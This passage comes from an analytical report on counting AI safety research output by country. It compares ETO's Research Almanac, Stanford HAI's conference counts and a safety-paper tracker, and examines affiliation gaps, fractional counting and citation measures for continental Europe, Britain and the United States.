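This matters for continental Europe because large federations do much of its research. The Max Planck Society consists of dozens of institutes, mostly in Germany, and CNRS runs laboratories across France, many of them jointly with universities. According to ROR's *Requesting registry updates*, a research institute may get its own entry if it is largely independent of its parent or if papers often name it alone. A paper from a Max Planck institute could therefore count for the institute and not for the society. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, also a federation,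 appears in the Almanac as one organisation, in third place with 494 papers. ETO doesn't say whether it treats Max Planck and CNRS the same way. If it splits them up, that alone could explain why they are missing from the top ten. If it doesn't, comparing them with a single university such as Carnegie Mellon unfairly favours the federations.

*Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined how the two databases assign papers to institutions. OpenAlex groups institutions using ROR's parent and child links, while Scopus, a commercial database, maintains its own profiles, so the same institution may be defined differently in each. OpenAlex covered German publications in leading journals well, but its affiliations were less precise than those in Scopus. According to the comparison, institutions' relative positions may be similar in both databases,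 but exact paper counts are less dependable.

Some authors have two employers. ETO records both, so if a professor in Zurich with a part-time job at an American company writes a paper alone, Switzerland and the United States each get a full paper, and the paper looks like an international collaboration. The OECD, which publishes its own AI statistics, warns in its methodological note *OpenAlex* that measures of collaboration between institutions may be too high where double affiliations are common. Waltman and van Eck would divide the author's share between the two employers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives each author only one institution, which is simpler but leaves out the second job.

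Fellowship programmes such as MATS raise a similar problem. A student from Warsaw who writes a paper during a fellowship could list the programme, their university in Warsaw, both, or neither as their affiliation. ROR usually leaves out funding schemes and projects that aren't organisations, and it looks for evidence that several people have named an organisation in their research. If a fellowship has no ROR entry, ETO uses a model to estimate its country. The paper could therefore count for Poland or for the country where the fellowship is based.

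Neither choice is wrong, since counting the paper as Polish shows where the student normally works and counting it for the fellowship shows who supported the project. But if many continental students do their first safety research at programmes in Berkeley or London, the Almanac's division between Europe and the hubs depends partly on which affiliation those students list.

### Papers without a country

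The 28% of organisations in ETO's corpus with no country is a share of distinct names, not of papers. A famous university with thousands of papers counts once, as does a misspelt start-up that may appear on only one. The share of papers affected could therefore be much smaller than 28%. However, papers with no affiliation text are also lost, and the 28% doesn't include them.

The Almanac's tables give some idea of how large the gap could be. The ten leading countries have a combined total of 31,796 safety papers, out of roughly 56,000 overall. That total counts papers shared between countries more than once, so at least 24,000 papers have no known author in any of the ten. These papers come from other countries or have no country on record, and the tables don't separate the two.

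ETO includes papers without a country in its worldwide total, which lowers every country's share. According to Stanford HAI, 39% of all AI publications from 2024 had no country. If the same were true of safety papers, the American share of papers with a known country would be 34% instead of 21%, and Germany's would be about 8% instead of 5%. The ratio between them would stay the same, so missing data distort the comparison only if they affect some countries more than others.

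Other estimates for OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources, vary widely. The OECD found affiliations for only about 51% of its AI publications. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found no country for 60% to 64% of works of all kinds from 2000 to 2005. Information can disappear at several points:

- **The publisher doesn't pass it on.** Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined over 13 million articles in journals from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 version of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 had an institution, but only 61% of those from 2025. In the version released that November, the figures were 84% and 54%. For Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, the new version had institutions for just 6.3% of articles from 2025. Jahn suspects that publishers had failed to share the data and that OpenAlex also had technical problems.
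- **The software can't match it.** Among Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex, *Beyond openness* (2025) found affiliation text for 68% but a recognised institution for only 44%. About a third of the articles that had an address lost it during matching.
- **The software matches it wrongly.** Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, report that a search for École des Ponts, a French engineering school, found 93% of its publications, but that 24% of the results belonged to other institutions. In another record, the algorithm had combined an author's employer with organisations from the funding section and a South Korean drug company.

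ETO does its own matching, so it may avoid some of the matching errors, but it can't match text that none of its sources have. Jahn found that the raw affiliation text was missing too, and that the decline in the September version began with articles from 2024, the last year in the Almanac. If continental researchers publish more of their safety work in Elsevier's journals than Americans do, continental Europe will lose more papers.

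arXiv's public interface provides preprints' titles, authors, categories, abstracts and dates, but not affiliations (*How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, 2023). *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?* (2022) used biology preprints partly because affiliations are easy to obtain from their server, bioRxiv, but not from arXiv. Software can look for affiliations on a paper's first page, but layouts vary. A later conference or journal version may supply them if the database merges the two records.

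Safety researchers rely heavily on preprints, and a paper that appears only on arXiv is probably more likely than a journal article to have no country assigned. This could lower the hubs' totals more than continental Europe's. The Elsevier gap might have the opposite effect. No published study seems to measure either effect for AI safety papers.

### Recounting the papers

Anyone can recount the papers with a public dataset, ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex*. It lists each work's OpenAlex identification number and whether ETO's model classifies the work as AI safety research. ETO updates the dataset monthly, and CSET offers it as a free 1.9-gigabyte download. It doesn't include countries or institutions, but readers can use the identification numbers to look up each paper's authors and their affiliations in OpenAlex.

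A fractional recount would select the safety papers from 2019 to 2024 and give each author an equal share. An author with several affiliations would divide that share among them. The credit for country *c* would be:

credit(*c*) = sum over all papers of (1/*n*) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of authors on a paper, and each *s* is the fraction of one author's affiliations that are in country *c*. In the five-author example, Switzerland gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6. If the German author also listed a French institute, Germany and France would get 0.1 each.

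Missing affiliations are a bigger problem for fractional counting than for whole counting. If OpenAlex lists no affiliation for two of the three Swiss authors, Switzerland still gets credit for one paper under whole counting. Under fractional counting it gets 0.2, and the analyst has to decide whether to leave the missing 0.4 unassigned or divide it among the authors whose countries are known. Publishing both versions would show how much this choice affects the results.

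The totals wouldn't match the Almanac exactly, because ETO combines OpenAlex with other sources and matches organisations itself. It would therefore be sensible to do a whole count from the same files first, so that comparing it with the fractional count shows the effect of fractional counting alone. Working from individual papers would also make it possible to treat continental Europe as a single unit and count a paper from Paris and Munich once.

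Nobody appears to have published such a recount of the safety papers. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a downloadable dataset on AI research in general, also uses whole counting, and its national totals can't be converted into fractional counts. The OECD offers both whole and fractional counts, and *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counts to show a falling combined share for the United States and the EU, but both sources cover AI as a whole. The closest work on safety is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which divides papers on generative AI among their authors' institutions. It compares companies with American universities and has no totals for European countries.

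## What the Research Almanac shows for Europe, the United States and Britain

No recount is available, so a comparison of national output has to rely on the Almanac's whole counts. ETO's current table lists the ten countries with the most AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024. Its growth column appears to compare each country's paper count in 2024 with its count in 2019.

| Country | Papers | Share of all safety papers | Growth |
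|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% |

American organisations took part in 11,829 papers, 63% more than the combined total of 7,265 for Germany, Britain, France and Italy. Double counting inflates that combined total. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a lead this large. If 80% of the papers from the four European countries are really about safety, the lead would disappear only if fewer than half of the American papers were.

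The order below China is much less certain. Germany, Britain and India are within 261 papers of one another, and fractional counting or a slightly different definition of safety could change their order. The English-language rule probably makes China's figure too low.

### Adding up continental Europe

Germany, France and Italy are the only continental European countries in the top ten, and their totals add up to 4,794. This is an upper bound on the number of distinct papers from the three countries, because joint papers are counted once for each country. To find the true number, an analyst would subtract the joint papers of each pair of countries, then add back the papers with authors in all three, which the subtraction removes completely.

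ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* dataset gives the number of joint AI safety papers for each pair of countries in each year, but omits any pair with fewer than 25 that year. A missing entry therefore means at most 24 joint papers. If all three pairs were missing in all six years, the overlap would be at most 3 × 6 × 24 = 432 papers, and the three countries would have at least 4,362 papers between them. If a pair is listed for a year, its published count would replace the 24 for that year.

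The same method doesn't work for the whole EU. Its 27 members form 351 pairs, which would make 2,106 entries over six years at one per pair per year. AI Supremacy Index's *Data Processing*, the documentation of a country ranking built on ETO's data, describes a safety file with only 181 entries for the whole world over 11 years. Most of the overlap within the EU must therefore be in the entries that ETO leaves out, which are individually small but could matter together.

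Other organisations have published regional totals that seem to include this double counting. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) calculates regional totals from Georgetown's national counts of AI papers in general. Those national counts are whole counts, so the regional totals will include some papers more than once.

ETO has published no safety total for the EU, Switzerland or the Netherlands, either in the Almanac's tables or in its articles about them. Another ETO dashboard, the Country Activity Tracker, might provide one for the EU. According to ETO's guide to the tracker, users can select the EU as a group and request a single figure for all its members. It is unclear from the guide whether a paper produced jointly in Munich and Paris would then count once or twice.

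Switzerland and the Netherlands are not in the Almanac's top ten, so each has at most 931 papers, the count for Japan. If both were close to that limit, together they would add nearly 1,862 papers to the total for the three largest producers, Germany, France and Italy. Spain, Sweden, Austria and other countries would add more. Continental Europe could therefore have well over 4,794 papers, even though that figure is too high for the three largest producers alone.

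### What ETO means by "European"

ETO has also given a share for "European" authors, which should count each paper once. It was 19% of about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022, or about 5,700 papers, and 18% of about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, or about 8,100. The American shares over the same periods were 40% and 30%.

Neither article defines "European", so it isn't certain that Britain is included. The best clue is in ETO's data files on countries' AI activity. AI Supremacy Index lists the groups of countries it removed from those files before ranking individual countries. The list has separate entries for "Europe" and "EU", and also includes Africa, Asia and Oceania, which suggests that ETO uses "Europe" for the whole continent, including Britain. However, the list doesn't name each group's members, and ETO may have grouped countries differently in its articles.

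If Europe's 18% includes Britain, the continental share is lower than 18% unless every British paper had a continental co-author. ETO ranked Britain third, ahead of Germany, but didn't state its share. If Britain had 5% of the papers from 2018 to 2023, continental Europe would have between 13% and 18%, depending on how many British papers also had continental authors. The American share of 30% would then be about 1.7 to 2.3 times as large as the continental share.

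According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 17% of 1.2 million AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had European authors, 18% had American authors and 25% had Chinese authors. Europe and the United States were therefore almost level in AI research overall, but the United States had twice Europe's share of safety research.

Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate of the share of each region's AI papers that were about safety: about 5.6% for the United States, 2.8% for Europe and 1.2% for China. Semafor reported similar figures from ETO for 2017 to 2021, 5% for the United States and 1% for China, but none for Europe. Europe had nearly as many AI papers as the United States, so on these numbers its smaller output of safety papers came from its researchers' choice of topics.

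That conclusion may not hold for the current data. The United States accounts for 21% of safety papers from 2019 to 2024. Its share of papers on AI in medicine in ETO's 2026 update is also 21%, and its share of papers on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, is 18%. If the United States still concentrates on safety far more than other countries do, its share of safety papers should exceed its shares in these other fields by a wider margin.

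### Universities and companies

Seven of the ten most productive organisations in the Almanac are American, two are Chinese and one, the Technical University of Munich, is European. It ranks ninth, with 340 papers.

| Organisation | Country | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 |
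| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | 452 |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 |
| Google | United States | 363 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 |

Munich's university contributed to about 13% of Germany's safety papers, compared with 5% of America's for Carnegie Mellon. No British organisation is in the top ten, so neither Oxford nor Cambridge can have more than 326 papers. Britain's 2,471 papers must therefore come from a fairly large number of institutions, or at least from several just outside the top ten.

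The organisation figures also show roughly how much of the American total comes from the Bay Area. Stanford and Berkeley together have at most 857 papers, or 7% of the national total. Adding every paper from Google, Meta and Nvidia, which are based there, brings the figure to 1,427, or 12%. Including smaller organisations would raise it further, but a large majority of American safety papers, as ETO defines them, probably have no author in the Bay Area.

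Google and Microsoft have the most papers among companies, followed by IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Meta (124). Robert Bosch, the only European company in the top ten, is eighth with 93, ahead of Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76).

Bosch probably ranks so high largely because ETO defines safety broadly. ETO also lists Bosch, BMW and Honda among the companies that publish the most on autonomy, and research on whether a self-driving car fails safely can count as both autonomy and safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten, so each has 76 papers or fewer. Bosch's lead over them is a poor guide to research on the safety of the most capable general models, especially since the corpus omits most lab blog posts.

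### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has published figures for three overlapping periods. The American share is much lower in each new set, while China's stays the same.

| Period | Safety papers | American share | Chinese share | "European" share | American papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | about 13,500 |
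| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | not given | 11,829 |

The number of American papers makes it hard to believe that the United States is rapidly losing its lead. Moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 replaces 2018 with 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the American total should have risen. Instead, it fell by about 1,700, so ETO's records for 2019–2023 must have changed.

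ETO revised its database in October 2025. According to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, a new method of matching authors to organisations added more than 3.5 million links to countries and 3 million to organisations. It also corrected existing links, and ETO warned that some publication counts had gone down as a result.

In the same revision, ETO removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and the corpus lost about 7% of its publications. ETO found the loss relatively uniform across regions and fields, with no notable effect on aggregate figures. This is reassuring for large fields, but safety is only about 2% of AI research, so an uneven loss there could easily go unnoticed in a check of the whole corpus.

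The list of leading organisations changed too much for one new year of papers to explain. In ETO's 2018–2023 figures, Google was first, Tsinghua was fifth, and American organisations held all the other places in the top ten. A year later, Google was seventh, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had risen from outside the top ten to third, and Munich's university had entered the list. The two periods share five of their six years, so new matching rules probably explain much of the change. These rules could also have helped Germany overtake Britain.

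The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, needs a different explanation, because ETO seems to have published the 2018–2023 figures before the revision. Between those two sets, the worldwide total rose by about 15,000 papers, but the American count rose by only 1,500, the Chinese by 1,800 and the European by 2,400. At least 9,300 of the additional papers came from other parts of the world or had no country on record. India's rapid growth could account for some of them, but probably not most, since India has only 2,327 papers in the latest period.

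A fall like this could come from an increase in papers with no assigned country, because they still count toward the worldwide total. For example, a database might have 1,000 papers, all with a known country, of which 400 are American. A later version has 2,000 papers, but 900 of them have no assigned country. If 40% of the other 1,100 are American, the United States has 440 papers. Its share of the total has fallen from 40% to 22%, even though its share of papers with a known country is still 40%.

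Missing country data is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 30% to 21%, since the revision added country links. Some papers may previously have counted as American by mistake. The new version may also contain more papers from countries outside the top ten. ETO hasn't published a comparison of its safety figures before and after the revision, so these effects can't be separated. The European share is also hard to interpret because it fell by one percentage point before the revision and ETO has given no figure since.

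### Growth since 2019

The growth rates in the current table are a better guide to change, because ETO calculated them all from the same version of the data. Output grew faster in Germany, Britain, France and Italy than in the United States. From 2019 to 2024, it grew by a factor of 2.39 in Germany and 1.66 in the United States, so German output rose by 44% relative to American output (2.39 ÷ 1.66 = 1.44). By the same measure, output rose by 32% in Britain, 26% in France and 66% in Italy.

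The table doesn't give the number of papers in each year. They can be estimated from the six-year totals if output grew at a steady rate:

| Country | 2019 (estimate) | 2024 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,510 | 2,500 |
| Germany | 270 | 640 |
| United Kingdom | 270 | 590 |
| France | 130 | 270 |
| Italy | 100 | 270 |

Real growth was probably less even, since ETO noted an especially big jump in worldwide safety research in 2023. Still, the estimates show how a country can catch up in percentage terms while falling further behind in number of papers. Germany went from about 18 papers for every 100 American ones to about 26, but the gap widened from roughly 1,240 papers a year to 1,860. Germany, France and Italy together increased their annual output by at most 690 papers, compared with about 1,000 for the United States.

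The estimates also put Germany and Britain level in 2019, with Germany slightly ahead by 2024. British research grew slightly more slowly than Germany's but faster than France's. The data give little support to the idea that British safety research as a whole was pulling ahead of the continent's over this period, though work in London, Oxford and Cambridge could have grown faster than the national total.

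These growth rates also have weaknesses. If European researchers increased their foreign collaborations more than Americans did, whole counting overstates European growth relative to American growth. Papers from 2024 may also be missing affiliations more often than papers from 2019. That would understate every country's growth, and it would distort the comparison if American papers were affected most.

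American research has also grown slowly outside safety. ETO found that American output in autonomy research grew by only 28% between 2019 and 2024, while the worldwide total grew by 165% and China's by 268%. Other countries may be catching up across much of AI, or ETO's corpus may be missing a growing share of American work in several fields. Either way, Europe's faster growth in safety papers need not mean that European researchers are turning towards safety in particular.

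ETO's warning against using the Almanac alone to judge who is "ahead" applies to all these figures. Countries also differ in how well they commercialise and deploy technologies, and in whether they have organisations that can use and govern them. Germany's lead of 117 papers is therefore no reason to think it is ahead of Britain in AI safety, and even the much larger American lead is only in published papers.

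## What counts of conference papers show

The Almanac counts safety papers from any journal, conference or archive. Other researchers count only papers from the leading AI conferences, which reject most submissions. Two of these counts are relevant to Europe's position. Stanford HAI's count covers "responsible AI" and gives totals by country. A public tracker released in 2026 covers AI safety in a narrower sense and gives totals by subject and organisation.

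### Responsible AI at six conferences

Stanford HAI covers four large conferences and two small ones. Of the large ones, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR specialise in machine learning, and AAAI deals with AI in general. The small ones are AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency.

Stanford's team searched the conference websites for papers with certain keywords and checked the results. They found 1,521 papers in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024. Of the 2025 papers, 641 dealt with security and safety, 462 with fairness and bias, 405 with transparency and explainability, and 248 with privacy and data governance. Some papers appear under more than one heading.

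Security and safety therefore account for only about 42% of the papers, and many safety researchers would choose different keywords for that heading. Stanford HAI's appendix lists "fraud detection" and "forensic analysis" as well as "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. "Alignment" isn't on any of the lists, so a paper on getting a model to follow human values qualifies only if it contains a listed keyword, such as "safety".

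*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), the previous edition of the same survey, gave the first figures for 2024. The table compares them with the figures for 2025. Entries marked "or fewer" are upper limits for countries outside that year's top ten.

| Country or territory | 2024, as first published | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 268 | 812 |
| United States | 669 | 394 |
| Singapore | 39 | 112 |
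| United Kingdom | 67 | 103 |
| Hong Kong | 46 | 98 |
| Australia | 31 or fewer | 84 |
| Germany | 80 | 68 |
| South Korea | 31 or fewer | 57 |
| Canada | 55 | 54 |
| Italy | 31 or fewer | 29 |
| India | 42 | 29 or fewer |
| Japan | 36 | 29 or fewer |
| Netherlands | 31 | 29 or fewer |

The ten highest country totals for 2025 add up to 1,811, more than the 1,521 papers found, so these must be whole counts, with some papers counted for more than one country. Neither edition explains how Stanford's team assigned papers to countries.

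### Why did the American count halve?

The 2026 edition gives different figures for 2024, with 788 American papers and 322 Chinese ones. On those figures, American output fell by exactly half in a year, from 788 to 394, while the worldwide total rose by 19%. The number of papers without any American author would have had to rise from 490 to 1,127. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall.

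The revised figures for 2024 are 18% higher for the United States and 20% higher for China than the ones Reuel published. The overall total of 1,278 and the four subject totals haven't changed, so Stanford's team seems to have kept the same papers and changed how it assigned them to countries, perhaps by filling in missing affiliations. The new method could explain a fall from 2024 to 2025 only if it treated the 2025 papers differently, for example because their affiliations came from another source.

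The appendices document only one change, in how the team checked papers. The keywords stayed the same. For the 2025 edition, people checked every paper the keywords found. For the 2026 edition, people checked only those found through the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model classified the rest from their titles and abstracts. This change is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the model would have had to reject hundreds of American papers and accept hundreds of Chinese ones using text that rarely mentions a country. The four subjects also grew at rates between 13% and 33%, which gives no sign of a sudden change in the kind of paper selected.

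Another possibility is that somebody swapped the labels for China and the United States in the 2025 figures. American output would then have gone from 788 to 812 and Chinese output from 322 to 394, which would be a much more ordinary year. Two details count against this:

- Stanford's map of papers from 2019 to 2025 has a top band that ends at 3,900. The United States had 3,158 papers up to 2024, as first published. Adding 394 gives 3,552, which fits the band, but adding 812 gives 3,970, which doesn't. This makes a slip in the bar chart alone unlikely, though an earlier error in the data would have affected the map too.
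- Singapore's count nearly tripled, Hong Kong's more than doubled, and Australia's rose from at most 31 to 84. Swapping two labels wouldn't change any of these. A real surge in Chinese research could, if many of the papers had co-authors in those places.

Other conference data support a Chinese lead, though one smaller than two to one. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, found that China had become the largest contributor to that conference of any region. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 entries for China and 9,058 for the United States, a Chinese lead of a third. The conference accepted only 5,275 papers, so these must be counts of authors. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, which counts whole papers using the Scopus database, still ranks the United States first and China second at ICLR.

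The American figure is the hardest to believe. American authors make up 35% of the NeurIPS entries for the eight leading countries, and perhaps 30% of all entries. At 30%, about 460 of Stanford's 1,521 papers would be American, and whole counting should raise that number.

Americans are also especially strong in research on fairness. *Whose fairness?* found 389 papers on AI bias with American authors and only 60 with Chinese authors. The United States had only 394 papers on all subjects at the six conferences, so if the same ratio held there, China could have had at most 61 of the 462 fairness papers. The other 751 Chinese papers would then make up 71% of all the papers not about fairness. That would be a remarkably high share, even under whole counting, given that Chinese authors have 46% of the NeurIPS entries for the eight leading countries. The ratio may well be different at machine-learning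 conferences, but it would have to be very different for Stanford's figures to look normal.

So the documented change of method probably doesn't explain the reversal. A real shift towards Asia may explain part of it, and a problem with the 2025 country data could explain the rest. Until Stanford's team explains the figures, the 2024 count is a safer basis for comparing continental Europe with the United States.

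### Continental Europe in Stanford's figures

According to Stanford HAI, European output grew until 2023, then fell in 2024 and 2025. The two editions give only one annual total for Europe, 298 papers in 2024, so the size of the fall is unclear. They also don't define "Europe" for this count. If it includes Britain, between 231 and 298 of the papers had continental authors, depending on how many of Britain's 67 also had them. Continental Europe would have had 35% to 45% as many papers as the United States in 2024, and at least three times as many as Britain.

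Britain overtook Germany in 2025. Germany's count fell from 80 papers to 68, while Britain's rose from 67 to 103. If the later revision raised Germany's 2024 figure by as much as America's, the German count fell from about 94. Germany had fewer papers even though the six conferences were growing. By Silva's count, they accepted 11,738 main-track papers in 2024 and 15,945 in 2025.

Some of this could be chance. Reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept, and if acceptances were independent, chance would typically move a count of 80 by about nine in either direction. Germany's lead of 13 papers in 2024 could easily be chance. Britain's lead of 35 in 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from the same country data as the doubtful American figure.

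France and Switzerland aren't in the top ten in either year. This is surprising because *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* names Germany and France as the most active EU countries at that conference and calls Switzerland's contribution remarkable.

France and Switzerland could both have just missed the 2024 list. Germany, Britain and the Netherlands had 178 papers between them, so at least 120 of Europe's 298 papers came from other European countries. None of those countries could have had more than 31, so at least four of them contributed. In 2025 Italy made the top ten with 29 papers, so France had no more than that, although it has more safety papers than Italy in the Almanac. France may publish less of this work at these conferences, or its papers may be missing affiliations more often.

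### Safety papers at three conferences

The tracker's makers used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model assigned each paper to one of several classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers risks from frontier models and from systems that pursue the wrong goals. Separate classes cover truthfulness, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and reliability and explainability.

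The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. The number grew from nine in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count is already 999, not including NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red teaming | 286 |
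| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Safety of several interacting systems | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Theory of agents | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| All other subjects | 27 |

The last row includes control, research on keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm. It has only nine papers, although it is prominent among people who worry about losing control of AI. Much of that work appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts, which the tracker leaves out.

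In Silva's count of papers at ten conferences, safety made up 6.4% of papers in 2025, close to the tracker's 6.1%. Interpretability was the largest subject in both. The two counts aren't fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models.

Silva also repeated part of the work with a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, but 85% of the time on whether that subject was central to the paper. One of the authors reviewed a set of disagreements and agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. This suggests that language models can apply a definition fairly consistently, but a paper near the boundary could be classified either way.

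That boundary matters for Europe because Praas and colleagues found that Europe specialises in explainable AI at NeurIPS, though they don't say whether their "Europe" includes Britain. The tracker counts interpretability as safety research, but not explainability for ordinary systems. Stanford's count could include both a paper from a group in Tübingen explaining how an image classifier recognises tumours and one from a group in Berkeley using similar mathematics to find out how a chatbot represents deception. The tracker would probably count only the Berkeley paper as safety research.

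### Lead organisations and affiliations

The tracker's makers also searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for the names of organisations, training programmes and funders on a list they had drawn up. A language model then checked each match. The results depend heavily on what earns an organisation credit:

| Rank | Papers led by the organisation | Papers with any author from it |
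|---|---|---|
| 1 | MATS, 48 | Google DeepMind, 107 |
| 2 | Mila, 46 | OpenAI, 74 |
| 3 | Google DeepMind, 42 | Anthropic, 51 |

A company counts as the lead organisation only if its staff led the work, so one DeepMind researcher among several university authors isn't enough. The rule is looser for fellowships, which can be credited with leading a paper even if they appear only in the acknowledgments, and this benefits MATS. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, also benefits, because the model readily credited organisations that aren't companies. The tracker's makers acknowledge that the model sometimes named Mila as the lead when Mila's researchers had only co-written or mentored a paper.

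Counting papers by any affiliation gives frontier labs credit for every collaboration. DeepMind's total under this rule is two and a half times its total by lead organisation, which suggests that its staff often join projects led by other organisations. Counting by lead organisation is better for finding out who starts and runs projects, while counting by affiliation shows how widely an organisation's staff take part.

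Neither ranking is much use for judging European universities. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers the makers could search have a confirmed connection to anything on their list. The organisation results would look the same whether the other 1,700 came from Zurich, Beijing or Pittsburgh.

Suppose a group at a German university publishes ten safety papers with money from the university and a national research council. If neither the university nor the council is on the list, none of these papers will appear in the organisation results. If one of the group's students writes an eleventh paper during a MATS fellowship, MATS may be credited with leading it, and the university's contribution still isn't counted.

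Lists like this tend to start from organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and many of those are American or British. The list that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used to extend their collection of safety papers includes Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute. It also includes the Prague-based Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, so continental groups can be listed if the safety community knows them. A university department that works on safety among many other subjects is easier to miss.

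Funding follows a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. European researchers with Open Philanthropy grants therefore have a connection to the list, while publicly funded colleagues may not.

This matters more as the field grows. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection to the list of specialist organisations, but only 150 of the 954 searchable papers from 2026 did. Most of the growth is coming from researchers outside those organisations, and these results don't show how many of them are in continental Europe.

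The tracker has no country totals, and its public website lets readers view papers by conference, year, subject, organisation and funder, but not by country. A researcher could calculate the totals by taking affiliations from the 2,328 listed papers themselves and matching them to a register of research organisations. The list is short enough to check by hand, which would avoid the missing affiliations that affect larger databases.

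### Selective conferences and the Almanac

Reuel also gives conference totals for 2019 to 2024, the same six years as the Almanac's current table. Britain ranked third over that period, so Germany can't have had more papers.

| Country | Safety papers in the Almanac | Responsible AI papers at six conferences |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 3,158 |
| China | 6,772 | 1,100 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 485 |
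| Germany | 2,588 | 485 or fewer |

The different order of Germany and Britain in the two sources must therefore come from the kinds of papers each source includes or how each assigns them to countries, not just from comparing six years with one.

The American lead is also larger at the conferences. The United States had 6.5 times as many conference papers as Britain, compared with 4.8 times in the Almanac, and at least 6.5 times as many as Germany, compared with 4.6 times. About 71% of the 4,428 conference papers had an American author.

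One reason is that the conferences are mainly for new machine learning methods or, in the case of FAccT and AIES, research on AI's effects on people, so applied engineering work like Bosch's usually appears elsewhere. The tracker's three conferences had 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, about 1% of the Almanac's total for the same years.

The tracker's three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so a country's count of accepted papers depends on how many papers its researchers submit and how well those papers do with reviewers. A low German count could mean that German papers were weaker or that German researchers preferred to publish in journals. Distinguishing between these explanations would require submission counts by country.

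The results also depend on which conferences are counted. Reuel warns that the count probably underestimates privacy research because some of it goes to specialist security conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* includes one conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning and five on language processing. Adding conferences like these could raise the count for a country whose safety researchers work mainly in computer security or linguistics. Silva found only 63 of 2,182 safety papers at the three ethics conferences, so leaving those conferences out has little effect on a narrow safety count, but it has a large effect on a count that includes fairness.

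The Almanac is still the better guide to how much safety research of any kind is done in Germany. Conference counts are more useful to someone choosing where to study or fund machine-learning research on safety, because they show which groups get papers past the reviewers that researchers in the field take most seriously. Counts by university would be more helpful than counts by country, but neither Stanford's report nor the tracker provides university counts for continental Europe.

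## Weighing papers by their citations

Conference reviewers judge a paper once, before it appears, while citations measure how often other researchers refer to it afterwards. Journal articles and preprints also have citations. Germany leads Britain in the Almanac's paper count, but its safety papers average 32.3 citations each, compared with 37.8 for British papers and 48.1 for American ones. Part of that gap depends on how the average is calculated.

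### Means, top-cited rates and normalisation

The mean is the total number of citations divided by the number of papers:

mean = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, gives the example of a group whose five papers have 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations. The mean is 6 citations per paper, although three of the five have 3 or fewer. If the first paper had 114 citations instead of 14, the mean would rise to 26 without any change in the other four.

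Real citation counts are usually this lopsided, or "skewed". A few famous papers can therefore decide a university's average, and sometimes a country's.

The usual remedy is to count highly cited papers:

top-cited rate = top-cited papers ÷ all papers

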